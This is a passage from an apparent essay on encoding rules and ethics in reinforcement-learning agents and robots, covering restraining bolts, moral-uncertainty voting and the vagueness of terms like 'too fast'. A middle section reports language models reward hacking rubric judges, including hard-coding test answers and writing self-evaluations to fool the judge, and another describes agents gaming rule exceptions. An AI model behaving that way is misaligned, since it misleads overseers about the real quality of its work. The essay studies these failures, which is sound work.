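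Gerdes and Thornton use the weights in the cost function to impose a ranking: the car avoids pedestrians and cyclists first, then other vehicles, then other objects. The car only has to classify what is in front of it, not predict injuries. They accept that the result will sometimes be worse overall, for example when lightly hitting a pedestrian would harm society less than heavy property damage. The ranking doesn't help in the corridor, because Ada and Ben belong to the same class.

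### Two robots heading for a hole

The roboticist Alan Winfield tested a conflict of this kind with physical robots and describes the results in *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (Robohub, 2014). One robot, the A-robot (after Asimov), had a "consequence engine" that simulated the robot and its surroundings to predict the outcome of each possible next action. Another, the H-robot, stood in for a human and headed straight for a virtual hole that it could not sense. The A-robot had the hole's location.

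If the human was equally safe whatever the A-robot did, the A-robot chose an action that was safe for itself. Otherwise it chose the action with the least unsafe outcome for the human. This rule resembles Asimov's First Law, under which a robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. In every run with one H-robot in danger, the A-robot left its route and moved into the H-robot's path, and the H-robot swerved to avoid a collision and missed the hole.

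Winfield's team then sent two H-robots towards the hole at about the same time. They deliberately gave the A-robot no rule for choosing between them, partly because Winfield thinks ethicists, not engineers, should write such a rule. In 33 runs, the A-robot saved one H-robot 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. Deng (2015), in *The Robot's Dilemma*, rounds the total failures to "almost half", though 14 out of 33 is 42%. In the videos, the A-robot sometimes started towards one H-robot, detected the other, changed course and reached neither, although it had time to save one.

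Winfield's team programmed this robot rather than training it, so its failures are not evidence about what reinforcement learning produces. A trained agent would probably not dither for long. If each lost H-robot costs 1, dithering scores −2 and sticking with either rescue scores −1, so training favours sticking with one. But the designer still has to choose how to score harm. A designer who reads the First Law literally might assign a cost of 1 to any run in which somebody comes to harm. Then, whenever the agent cannot save both people, saving one scores no better than saving neither, and it has no reason to attempt a rescue. Even with a cost for each victim, small accidents of position or of the training run would determine which of two equally endangered people the agent learns to save.

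### Duties that begin when another is broken

A contrary-to-duty obligation applies when an agent violates another obligation. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of an agent that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if the cabinet is not full, ought to place an order. For the care robot, an example would be the rule "do not enter a bedroom at night; if you enter, leave at once".

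Designers of safe agents often write constraints in temporal logic, which adds operators such as $\Box$ ("always") and $\bigcirc$ ("at the next step") to ordinary logic. With $B$ for "the robot is in the bedroom", the obvious translation of the rule is

$$\Box \neg B \;\wedge\; \Box\,(B \rightarrow \bigcirc \neg B)$$

The second half of the formula is redundant because "whenever it is in the bedroom, it leaves" is automatically true if the robot is never in the bedroom. The whole formula is therefore equivalent to $\Box \neg B$. Once the robot has entered, the formula is false whatever it does next, so an agent trained to maximise its chance of satisfying the formula has a reason to stay out but no reason to leave.

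Standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, has the same problem. It counts something as obligatory if it is true in every ideal world, and a world in which the robot has entered the bedroom is not ideal even if the robot leaves at once. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) concludes that dividing worlds into ideal and non-ideal is too coarse and that several levels are needed. In the bedroom example, staying out is best, entering and leaving at once is worse, and entering and staying is worst.

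Numerical penalties can express three levels, but a careless designer can easily put them in the wrong order. Suppose the robot could earn a reward of 3 by tidying the bedroom, which would keep it there for four extra steps. The table shows its total undiscounted score under three schemes.

| Behaviour | Lose 10 on entry | Lose 10 on entry and 2 per extra step | Lose 10 on entry, gain 12 for leaving at once |
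|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Enter and leave at once | −10 | −10 | 2 |
| Enter and tidy | −7 | −15 | −7 |

With only a penalty for entering the bedroom, the robot stays out if it can. But if someone pushes it through the door, it will stay and tidy, because it has already incurred the penalty. Adding a separate penalty for each extra step in the bedroom puts the outcomes in the right order. Rewarding the robot for leaving is the worst of the three options, because it will enter the bedroom in order to leave.

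As a robot gets better at staying out of bedrooms, it gets less practice at leaving them. It may also never enter one during a test that only observes the trained robot at work. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* avoids this testing problem by forcing the trained agent to make the forbidden move and then checking whether it meets the secondary obligation from there.

### Restraining bolts

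A restraining bolt, a technique De Giacomo and colleagues introduced in 2019, adds rules to a reinforcement learner as extra rewards. Each rule is a temporal logic formula with its own reward. According to AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), a designer can therefore assign different rewards to a primary obligation and to its contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies when the primary one is violated.

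Rewarding compliance goes wrong when a rule applies only under some condition. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, work through a case in which a merchant travels to market and must not take wood from trees. It earns 50 for each resource it collects and 100 for each one it sells. The bolt pays it $r$ for every step on which it does not break the rule, including all the steps with no tree in sight. Starting from a square where bandits attack, the merchant has three plans:

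- obey the rule, collecting and selling only ore;
- break the rule, collecting and selling both ore and wood;
- stay with the bandits for 15 steps, collecting $r$ each time, and then lose 50.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the merchant prefers obeying to taking the wood only if the reward $r$ is above 103.1, and prefers obeying to idling only if $r$ is below 60.0, so no reward satisfies both conditions. In their experiments, agents also got stuck in cycles to keep collecting rewards for compliance.

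Neufeld and colleagues therefore designed a normative restraining bolt, which punishes violations instead of rewarding compliance. In the merchant's case, obeying then scores 75.4 and idling −10.3, and any punishment above 103.1 protects the tree. The bolt tracks each rule with a small automaton, much like the reward machines described earlier, and subtracts that rule's punishment whenever the automaton registers a violation. It can represent exceptions, deadlines and contrary-to-duty obligations. However, designers had to set the size of each punishment by trial and error.

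In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan removed most of that guesswork by using multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), with each rule as a separate objective. People rank the rules, and an algorithm that builds on Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' ethical embedding computes punishments large enough to enforce the ranking. In one test, the agent had to avoid dangerous areas and reach a market by a deadline, with the deadline ranked higher. According to AIhub, it crossed a dangerous area once, because it would otherwise have been stuck at the start, and later took a safe path although a dangerous one offered more resources.

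The same work gives conditions under which an agent needs no ranking of the rules. A "maximally compliant" policy minimises the discounted count of violations for every rule at once. Such a policy exists if, in every state, at least one action is best for all the rules, and it cannot exist if there are dilemmas. Because violations are discounted, the agent gains by delaying one it cannot prevent. With a discount factor of 0.9, a ten-step delay cuts the violation's weight to about 0.35.

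### Exceptions settled by argument

A designer specifies the exceptions in a restraining bolt. In the doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) instead has several interested parties, such as a taxi company or the police, argue about exceptions during training. A program represents each party by the arguments that party would make and the arguments those would defeat.

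One example is the rule that a car must not stop on the road. The taxi company's model contains the argument that the vehicle is a taxi, which attacks the rule. The police model contains the argument that there is a parking space nearby, which attacks the taxi company's argument. The program accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever those arguments attack, and repeats these steps with the remaining arguments. If there is a parking space nearby, the program rejects the taxi company's argument and the rule stands. Otherwise, the taxi may stop.

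If the rule still applies and the taxi breaks it, the program reports a violation. The taxi learns separate estimates of future reward and future violations for each action. It ranks actions by violations first and uses reward only to break ties. In Alcaraz's example, stopping in the road for a passenger is worth 100 but breaks a rule, and driving on at 70 km/h is worth 80 but breaks another. Driving to the parking space is worth 60 at 50 km/h and 40 at 30 km/h, both without a violation, so the taxi drives at 50 km/h. In a simulated town of 100 squares with three rules, an agent trained for two million steps soon learned to avoid violations and earned close to the best possible reward.

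This design builds on an earlier agent by Neufeld. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) warned that this agent might miss conflicts and contrary-to-duty obligations, and suggested grading penalties by how much of the rule system an agent violates. Counting violations is a simple way to do this, and it puts the bedroom cases in the right order, with none for staying out, one for entering and leaving, and at least two for entering and staying. Alcaraz also advises leaving the count undiscounted in tasks of limited length, which removes the incentive to delay. But a plain count treats two trivial breaches as worse than one grave breach. To correct this, a designer must add weights or a ranking, which still requires comparing the rules.

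An agent may also exploit exceptions. Alcaraz calls the gaming of rules "norm avoidance", a problem similar to reward hacking. For example, a taxi that is allowed to exceed the speed limit when its passenger is late could drive slowly until the passenger is late and then speed, without a recorded violation. Alcaraz doubts that designers can realistically prevent this by writing exceptions more carefully, because conceptual flaws have gone unnoticed many times in the history of computing. The doubt seems justified, since an agent that has practised millions of times may easily trigger an exception that looks harmless in a rule book.

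### When moral theories disagree

People may also disagree about which moral theory should produce the rules. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained agents to act on several theories at once. Each theory $i$ scores actions with a function $W_i$ and has a credence $C_i$, the designer's degree of belief in it. The simplest method is to maximise the weighted sum

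$$R = \sum_i C_i W_i$$

This works only if the theories share a scale. Expressing one theory's scores in units a million times smaller makes its numbers a million times larger, so it dominates every decision. Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that utilitarianism, which adds up benefits and harms, shares a scale with theories based on duties. They therefore let the theories vote, each with influence proportional to its credence.

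In their first method, *Nash voting*, each theory has the same budget of votes for an episode and learns how to use it to get the outcomes it prefers. They tested this on small grid versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit $X$ people unless the agent diverts it towards one bystander. The theory with the higher credence always won, however large $X$ was, because both theories cast all their votes for their preferred action. When an episode contained two trolley problems in a row, the theories could benefit from saving votes, and the stakes began to affect the outcome.

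Nash voting also failed to produce compromises. In another version of the trolley problem, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley (utilitarian score −1, duty-based score −4), divert it towards two people (−2 and −1) or do nothing ($-X$ and 0). Diverting the trolley is a reasonable compromise when the credences in the two theories are close, but the agent never chose it, apart from minor artefacts.

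Their second method, *variance voting*, does not let theories vote tactically. It computes each theory's expected score $Q_i(s,a)$ for every action, subtracts the average $\mu_i(s)$ over actions and divides by the typical spread $\sigma_i$. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the agent chooses the action that maximises

$$\sum_i C_i\,\frac{Q_i(s,a) - \mu_i(s)}{\sigma_i}$$

This method did respond to the stakes and find compromises, but adding an option that neither theory favours can change its decisions. In a trolley problem simplified to a single choice, with five people on the track, the utilitarian scores are −1 for diverting the trolley and −5 for doing nothing, and the duty-based scores are −1 and 0. After division by the spread, the two options are 2 units apart under each theory, so the theory with more than half the credence wins. Suppose there is also a "doomsday"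 button, which Ecoffet and Lehman score at −300 for the utilitarian theory and −10 for the duty-based one. It has the lowest score under both theories, but it increases the utilitarian spread from 2 to about 140 and the duty-based spread from 0.5 to about 4.5. The gap between diverting and doing nothing shrinks to 0.03 units for the utilitarian theory and 0.22 for the duty-based one, so the trolley is diverted only if utilitarianism has a credence above about 89%.

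Some flaw of this kind is unavoidable. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that a deterministic voting system must be a dictatorship if it always respects unanimous preferences and ignores irrelevant options. A more basic problem for a rule-bound agent is that the method assumes ordinary numbers can represent each theory's preferences. Shakerinava and colleagues' work implies that they cannot do so for a theory with an absolute prohibition. The prohibition would have to be replaced with a large finite penalty before the theory could be included in the vote. Voting also does not reduce the work of evaluation, since people must supply a scoring function for every theory, the credences and the voting method.

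Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, question the use of a single moral reward even within one moral theory. Metanormative theory, which studies what moral standards have in common with other standards such as those of prudence or law, distinguishes an overall verdict from the reasons that contribute to it. Suppose you can save a drowning child only by breaking a promise to meet a friend for dinner. You ought to save the child, but your promise still counts, so you owe your friend an apology. A single reward adds the reasons together, so it allows for only one kind of moral reason. The duty to apologize is much like a contrary-to-duty obligation, and an agent whose score records only the total loses the information that it owes an apology.

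Giving each value its own reward preserves that information. Knoks and Slavkovik consider this an improvement, but object to Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' more recent work because it ranks the values in the same order in every situation. Saving a child from drowning in a pond outweighs keeping a promise, but an important promise may outweigh a small benefit to a child. A designer could let the ranking vary with the situation, but someone would then have to specify the ranking for every situation the robot might meet.

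### Training dispositions instead of rules

Difficulties like these lead some researchers to give up on rules as the main target. Ghasemi and Crowley find rules brittle and would train virtues instead. They also object that rule-based methods do not produce lasting habits, and they would judge an agent by whether its good behaviour survives a change of partners or incentives. This criticism is partly justified for a restraining bolt, which teaches an agent to avoid listed violations in the world where it trained.

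A disposition also needs an evaluation to train it. One method that Ghasemi and Crowley recommend, affinity-based reinforcement learning, starts from a "virtue prior" $\pi_0$, a set of probabilities with which a virtuous agent would take each action. The learner maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda L$$

where $L$ is the mean squared difference between its own action probabilities and those of the prior, and $\lambda$ sets how much that difference matters. In a game based on *Papers, Please*, larger values of $\lambda$ made the agent choose the honest action more often. But somebody has to write $\pi_0$, and Ghasemi and Crowley acknowledge that this is hard in complex problems. Their other main proposal, learning from virtuous examples, requires somebody to decide which examples are virtuous.

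The method also fits poorly with a rule that allows no violations. Suppose that a considerate robot always knocks before it enters a room, so the prior gives knocking a probability of 1. If skipping the knock gains $g$ in reward and the robot skips it with probability $q$, it maximises $gq - \lambda q^2$, and the best choice is

$$q = \frac{g}{2\lambda}$$

With $g = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 10$, the robot barges in once in every hundred visits. A larger $\lambda$ makes this rarer but never eliminates it. Ghasemi and Crowley's proposed architecture has a hard filter for non-negotiable constraints, which screens actions before the virtuous policy chooses one. Its designers would still have to write those constraints and decide what the robot should do when it cannot satisfy them all.

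## Crisp evaluation and the vague terms that prevent it

The rules discussed so far could conflict or have exceptions, but their words were clear. For example, a robot is either in the bedroom at night or it is not. Premise 2 concerns rules such as "do not hurt or frighten her", whose words have borderline cases. This section first explains what an evaluation without such cases provides.

### Four ways to fall short of a crisp evaluation

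Let $\xi$ stand for one complete behaviour, such as a single handover of the cup, and $h(\xi)$ for everything the system records about it. An evaluation $C$ is crisp if some program $f$ gives

$$C(\xi) = f(h(\xi))$$

for every possible behaviour. The verdict can be a number as well as a yes or a no. It can also be a bad verdict, since a function that gives every handover a cost of 0 is perfectly crisp.

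By this definition, almost any cost function that runs on a computer is crisp, including a neural network once its training has stopped. But the evaluation the designer wants the program to reproduce may not be crisp, whether it comes from the woman, her nurse, or the rule itself. It can fail to be crisp in four ways.

- Noise changes a verdict by chance, as when the nurse means to press "fine" and hits the wrong button.
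- Vagueness leaves a case without a clear verdict, even though the record is complete and the judge is careful.
- A missing factor gives two handovers the same record although they deserve different verdicts.
- Disagreement gives one handover two steady verdicts, as when the nurse always accepts a brisk approach and the woman's daughter never does.

More data reduces noise if the errors are independent and unbiased. If a speed sensor has a typical error of 0.05 m/s, the average of 100 readings has a typical error of 0.005 m/s. A missing factor, such as whether the woman was asleep, requires a different kind of data. When people disagree, more data only measures how they are split. If 620 out of 1,000 nurses object to an approach, the share among all nurses is probably within 3 points of 62%, but somebody still has to decide whether 62% is enough to forbid it. Whether data can resolve vagueness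 depends on what vagueness is, which philosophers dispute.

### Definite checks and written rubrics

In some tasks the intended evaluation is crisp or nearly crisp. A program can determine who has won a game of Go, whether a proof checker accepts a proof and whether code passes its tests. Developers train language models on such tasks by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards the model when its answer passes the check. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) describes this method as highly effective in mathematics and coding.

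Models can also exploit a definite check, for example by writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers. According to *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reward hacking under verifiable rewards mostly takes the form of gaming explicit rules. But once someone notices the trick, they can add a test that catches it, and the new test also gives a definite result.

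Medical advice and most other open-ended work have no such check. Developers therefore write a rubric, which is a list of criteria with weights $w_k$, and have a second language model act as judge. The judge marks each criterion as met ($s_k = 1$) or not met ($s_k = 0$), and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

A rubric for the cup might include "asks before approaching" (weight 1), "moves gently" (weight 2) and "stops if she hesitates" (weight 3). If the judge accepts every item except "moves gently", the reward is 4/6, or about 0.67. The judge had to score "gently" as either 0 or 1 to produce that number, so the reward is less definite than it looks.

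*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) measured the effects of training a model on such scores for a long time. Yang and colleagues trained models on medical and scientific questions with a cheap judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one from another developer graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. In the largest model's medical run, both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score climbed to 72%. On the science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak. The stronger judge also makes mistakes, but Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias would shift its whole curve up or down, so it could not explain why its score fell while the cheap judge's rose. They suspect that general criteria such as "well-organized" encourage shortcuts. A model can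 satisfy that criterion by opening every answer with a bulleted summary, whatever the content.

Mahmoud and colleagues cite two teams that had seen signs of this in 2025. One found models writing long evaluations of their own work to fool the judge, and the other warned that gains under self-grading might not convince a stronger evaluator. In their own experiments, Mahmoud and colleagues separate the judge's errors from the rubric's faults by comparing the judge with a panel of three stronger models. At the start of medical training with a weak judge, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that the judge had newly credited. By the end, that share had risen to 65%. With a better judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

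A better judge could not make up for an incomplete rubric. In the medical run with the better judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it applied the rubric. When it judged without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for containing something, and less than 9% rewarded them for avoiding errors or other faults. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this is because listing what an answer should include is far easier than listing all the ways it can go wrong. A rule such as "do not frighten her" covers only things to avoid, so its rubric would be harder to write.

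The known remedies help only partly. Yang and colleagues dropped up to about half of the criteria at random at each training step so that the model could not rely on any one of them. In the largest model's science run, this raised the average late score from 50.4% to 57.4%, but the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a method that prioritizes crisp criteria, which a program can check, and shows the judge only the evidence it needs for the rest.

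Vagueness explains only some of these failures. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. In 36% of them, the criterion had several requirements and the answer met only some, so giving credit was a plain error. The incomplete rubric is a case of missing factors. These studies also concern written answers, not robots. Still, they show that training tends to exploit a judge's room for interpretation, which vague words give to every judge.

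### What makes a word vague

Some borderline cases are temporary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese. She can calculate his body mass index and, if that leaves doubt, consult a weight-for-height chart. The boy is an absolute borderline case only if no possible inquiry could settle the question. Similarly, a robot with a poor sensor may be unsure whether it is moving too fast because it does not know its speed. A better sensor removes the doubt about speed, but if the speed turns out to be 0.6 m/s, it may still be unclear whether that is too fast.

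Vague words also give rise to a paradox, which philosophers call the sorites, after the Greek word for "heap". A version for the robot goes as follows:

1. An approach at 0.1 m/s is not too fast.
2. If an approach at some speed is not too fast, then an approach 0.001 m/s faster is not too fast either.
3. Therefore, after 1,900 such steps, an approach at 2 m/s is not too fast.

The conclusion is absurd, yet it is hard to identify the step where the reasoning fails. Setting a cut-off in a cost function means choosing one. If the cut-off is 0.5 m/s, the cost jumps from 0 to 1 over a difference in speed that neither the woman nor her nurse could perceive.

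An engineer can define "too fast" as "above 0.5 m/s", but the encyclopedia's entry describes definitions like this as changing the topic to something that only sounds the same. There may be good reasons to change it, and the entry suggests judging such a definition by its simplicity, its usefulness and how much of the word's ordinary use it preserves. A robot moving at 0.49 m/s obeys the definition but may still be moving too fast in the sense the woman had in mind.

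### One speed under three accounts of vagueness

Suppose everyone agrees that a robot's speed is acceptable below 0.4 m/s and too fast above 0.8 m/s. "Too fast" begins somewhere in between, and the robot moves at 0.6 m/s. Three philosophical accounts of vagueness each suggest a way to score that speed.

Epistemicists hold that "too fast" has a sharp boundary and that nobody knows where it is. The engineering counterpart is a probability distribution over possible thresholds $T$. If every threshold between 0.4 and 0.8 is equally likely, then

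$$\Pr(T \le 0.6) = \frac{0.6 - 0.4}{0.8 - 0.4} = 0.5$$

Evidence should change this number. If the engineer learns for certain that 0.5 m/s is acceptable, the threshold must lie between 0.5 and 0.8 m/s, and the probability that 0.6 m/s is too fast falls to one third.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson, epistemicism's best-known defender, would expect such learning to stop short of the exact boundary. *Vagueness*, a chapter in the *Routledge Companion to Philosophy of Language*, explains that on his view the boundary depends on exactly how people use the word, so a slight change in usage would move it. Anyone who correctly classifies a case very close to the boundary is therefore right partly by luck, and so does not know the answer. More facts about the case do not help, because the uncertainty is about where the word stops applying. An engineer can reduce the range of uncertain cases by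 studying how people talk about speed, but on this view can never eliminate it.

Degree theorists, such as Nicholas Smith, hold instead that a sentence can be partly true. Engineers express this with a fuzzy membership function, which gives the degree to which something falls under a word. A straight line is the simplest choice:

$$\mu(v) = \frac{v - 0.4}{0.8 - 0.4}, \quad \text{so } \mu(0.6) = 0.5$$

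This 0.5 is the degree to which 0.6 m/s counts as too fast, not a measure of ignorance. Someone who knew everything about the robot and the English language would still assign the same value. A survey might show that the engineer drew the curve badly, but no discovery could turn the borderline case into a plain yes or no.

Supervaluationists hold that ordinary usage leaves the boundary of "too fast" undecided. They count any threshold between 0.4 and 0.8 m/s as an acceptable way to make the term precise, called an admissible sharpening. A sentence is true if it is true under every admissible sharpening, false if it is false under every one, and otherwise neither. Fine argues in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* that making a vague sentence more precise should preserve any truth value it already had. Since a borderline sentence can be sharpened into either a truth or a falsehood, it cannot have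 been either to begin with. "0.6 m/s is too fast" is borderline, so it is neither true nor false. The theory does not weight the sharpenings, so the fraction of them that make the sentence true has no meaning in it.

| Account | Engineering treatment | Result at 0.6 m/s | Can more evidence settle the case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown sharp boundary | Probability over thresholds | 0.5 | It can change the number |
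| Degrees of truth | Fuzzy membership function | 0.5 | No, it can only correct the curve |
| Admissible sharpenings | Satisfy all of them, or leave the case undecided | No verdict | No |

A robot trained by reinforcement learning learns the same policy whether a cost of 0.5 in its reward represents a probability or a degree. The difference matters to the designer, who has a reason to collect more data if the number is a probability but not if it is a degree.

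The choice between probabilities and degrees of truth also matters when a rule combines several vague words. Suppose the robot is a borderline case of both "too fast" and "too close", with a value of 0.5 for each. If the two thresholds are independent, the probability that it is too fast or too close is 0.75. The usual fuzzy rule takes the larger of the two degrees, which is still 0.5, so a robot that is already borderline on speed gets no extra penalty for also being borderline on distance. The encyclopedia's entry describes a similar objection, that degrees of truth cannot explain why it is safer to call a borderline man "tall or of average height" than "tall".

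Another way to arrive at 0.5 is to ask people. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness*, the mathematician Émile Borel proposed in 1907 that speakers can apply a vague word differently, so its use follows a smooth curve. An engineer could measure this curve and find, for example, that half of all nurses call 0.6 m/s too fast. But the curve measures how people divide, and the data would not distinguish a nurse who hesitated before answering from one who was sure.

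The most natural policy for a rule-bound agent is to obey the rule under every sharpening. The robot then stays below 0.4 m/s and takes at least 7.5 seconds to cover 3 metres, compared with under 4 seconds at 0.8 m/s. Alternatively, it can treat borderline cases as undecided and ask the woman, or a trainer can leave them out of the training data. But satisfying every sharpening may be impossible when a rule has both a vague upper limit and a vague lower limit. Suppose the woman also becomes anxious if the arm approaches too slowly, and that "too slowly" stops applying somewhere between 0.3 and 0.5 m/s. To satisfy every sharpening, the robot would have to move at 0.5 m/s or more and also below 0.4 m/s. With a single pair of thresholds, say 0.45 and 0.7 m/s, any speed between them would be acceptable.

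All three treatments also depend on the figures 0.4 and 0.8, which ordinary speech fixes no more precisely than the boundary between them. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, since "borderline" itself has borderline cases. A cautious designer can widen the range to 0.3–0.9, which makes a mistake about its ends less likely but leaves more cases without a clear answer.

### Cases nobody thought of

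In the speed example, every possible approach falls somewhere on a scale. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann pointed out in the 1940s that words can also fail in situations that lie on no scale. "Cat" seems clear, but if a creature that looked like a cat grew to an enormous size, or came back to life after dying, nobody would know whether to call it a cat. Waismann called this possibility open texture. A word has it even if it has no borderline cases at present.

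The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to rules. In his example, a rule that forbids vehicles in a park plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or a toy car. Hart argued that general rules have a core of settled meaning and an uncertain edge, where a judge must use discretion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, legal theorists still dispute whether this discretion comes from the vagueness of legal terms or merely from their generality.

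A robot can face the same problem. Suppose it must not touch the woman without asking, and its designer defines touching as any contact force on the gripper. A nurse then has it spread a blanket over her knees, and only the blanket touches her. Somebody has to decide whether the rule covers this. The trouble isn't a missing factor, since the robot's record may contain every relevant fact. Neither a membership curve nor a probability over thresholds helps, because the case isn't halfway between two clear ones. If the cost function was written before the question came up, the result will depend on a definition that wasn't chosen with this case in mind.

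### Arvan's trilemma

Arvan argues in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics* that the usual ways of giving a machine moral words all fail: fixing one strict meaning, letting the machine interpret the word, and having it learn the meaning from human behaviour.

Giving a vague term a strict meaning produces verdicts that people reject. A programmer might read Kant's principle that we must never treat people merely as means as "never initiate physical force against a human being". That would forbid a robot from pulling someone off an unsafe bridge. The programmer can add an exception for rescues, but people do not agree on a complete list of exceptions, and Arvan doubts that such a list could capture values like kindness and friendship.

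A machine that is free to interpret its rules can find a reading that excuses almost anything. In the film *I, Robot*, a computer that must not allow humans to come to harm concludes that it should take away their freedom. Ruling out that reading brings back the strict meaning and its problems. Arvan thinks, for instance, that a machine might be right to restrain humanity temporarily if that were the only way to prevent a nuclear war. People disagree so widely over such cases that there is no accepted amount of interpretive freedom to program into a machine.

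A machine that learns from people's behaviour learns their faults along with their virtues. Arvan gives the example of a Microsoft chatbot that in less than a day learned from its users to produce racist and genocidal statements.

Arvan tests the argument on GenEth, a program that generalises from ethicists' judgements of simple cases. It matched the answers of five ethicists 88% of the time on 24 multiple-choice questions. Arvan replies that many of the questions were easy, such as what to do about a bale of hay in the road, and that a count of matches doesn't measure how bad the mismatches are. Even a machine that agrees with people 99% of the time is unacceptable if it does something monstrous in the remaining 1%. This objection is especially strong against a rule-bound agent.

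The trilemma is weaker for narrow rules than for broad ones. Arvan's main examples are broad principles such as "respect humanity" and "do not kill", whose exceptions people have debated for centuries. But a hospital may well be able to agree on one strict meaning of "too hot" for a cup of tea. Arvan's solution is to build machines that imagine possible futures and pasts from different people's perspectives, and so come to respect a range of meanings that the community negotiates and keeps revising. This range resembles a set of admissible sharpenings, and a designer would still have to find its current limits.

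### Fuzzy ethical controllers

Some engineers have tried to represent vague terms with fuzzy logic. Narayanan (2019), in *When is it right and good for an intelligent autonomous vehicle*, argues that hard-wired rules leave a vehicle unable to handle situations nobody programmed, and uses fuzzy logic to decide when a car is justified in taking over from its driver. Pickering and Burnham (2022), in *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making*, consider a car that must hit either a barrier or a group of pedestrians. Their system predicts how far the barrier would crush the car and how fast the car would strike the pedestrians. It then uses fuzzy sets to put the injuries from both collisions on a common scale of cost and steers towards the lower cost, so the way the designer lines up the two injury curves helps determine who gets hurt.

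*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) discusses a case in which a nursing home resident asks a robot to open the curtains. The robot should open them if she is dressed. If she is undressed, it should refuse unless she is highly distressed.

Both "dressed" and "highly distressed" are vague. Each garment has a score, and the resident counts as dressed if the total reaches 0.8. A sock at 0.12 and a hat at 0.11 add up to 0.23, so a resident who wears only those is undressed. The robot calculates distress in three steps from age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature.

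1. Membership functions convert each input into degrees of labels such as "medium" and "high".
2. Rules combine the labels into a level of distress, for example "if the resident is old and her blood pressure, heart rate and temperature are all high, distress is high". A rule applies with strength $w_i$, the lowest of its four degrees.
3. The robot averages the typical values $D_i$ of the levels, which are 0.2 for low, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for high:

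$$D^{*} = \frac{\sum_i D_i w_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Engineers call the last step defuzzification. In the paper's example, the result is 0.635, which is above the threshold of 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains on an undressed woman.

The calculation treats "distressed" as a matter of degree, but at the end the robot must either open the curtains or leave them closed. Assadi and Inverardi set the threshold at 0.6 because they judge that "high" distress dominates above that value. Under their averaging formula, this is not always true. If only the medium and high rules apply, a result of 0.635 means that the medium rules carry 55% of the weight and the high rules 45%. Had the designers given high distress a typical value of 0.7 instead of 0.8, the same weights would yield 0.59 and the curtains would stay closed. Nobody could say which typical value is correct, yet the woman's privacy depends on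 the choice. The paper presents the case as an illustration and does not compare the robot's decisions with the judgments of residents or nurses.

Philosophers raise the same objection to degrees of truth in general. They argue that the theory replaces one artificially sharp boundary with infinitely many, such as the boundary between sentences that are true to degree 0.323 and those that are slightly truer. Mark Sainsbury commented that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". For the robot, the straight line gave 0.6 m/s a degree of 0.5. A curve that squares the same fraction gives 0.25, and ordinary usage gives no reason to prefer either.

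A degree theorist can reply that a polygon with enough sides comes very close to a circle, even though no single straight line does. This reply has some practical merit in training. If a robot speeds up from 0.599 to 0.601 m/s, a cut-off at 0.6 raises its cost from 0 to 1, while the straight-line membership function raises it by 0.005. Small errors in the curve therefore matter little as long as the robot only has to minimise its total cost. The advantage disappears when a rule requires a yes-or-no answer, because the designer must then put a threshold on the degrees.

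### Replacing "harm" with newtons

Makers of industrial robots have taken the strict approach and made it work within limits. Some robots work near people without a fence, so their makers need to know how hard a robot may bump into someone. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that gives maximum forces and pressures for 29 regions of the body. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) reports that a 2025 revision of the main robot safety standard, ISO 10218-2, incorporated this specification. The method of limiting force is now a formal requirement, but the tables of limits are in an informative annex, which is not mandatory.

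The standard distinguishes quasi-static contact, in which the robot clamps a part of the body that cannot move away, from transient contact, in which it strikes a part that can recoil. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* reports that the typical pain threshold for transient contact is about twice that for quasi-static contact. Force limits apply to blunt surfaces and pressure limits to sharper ones.

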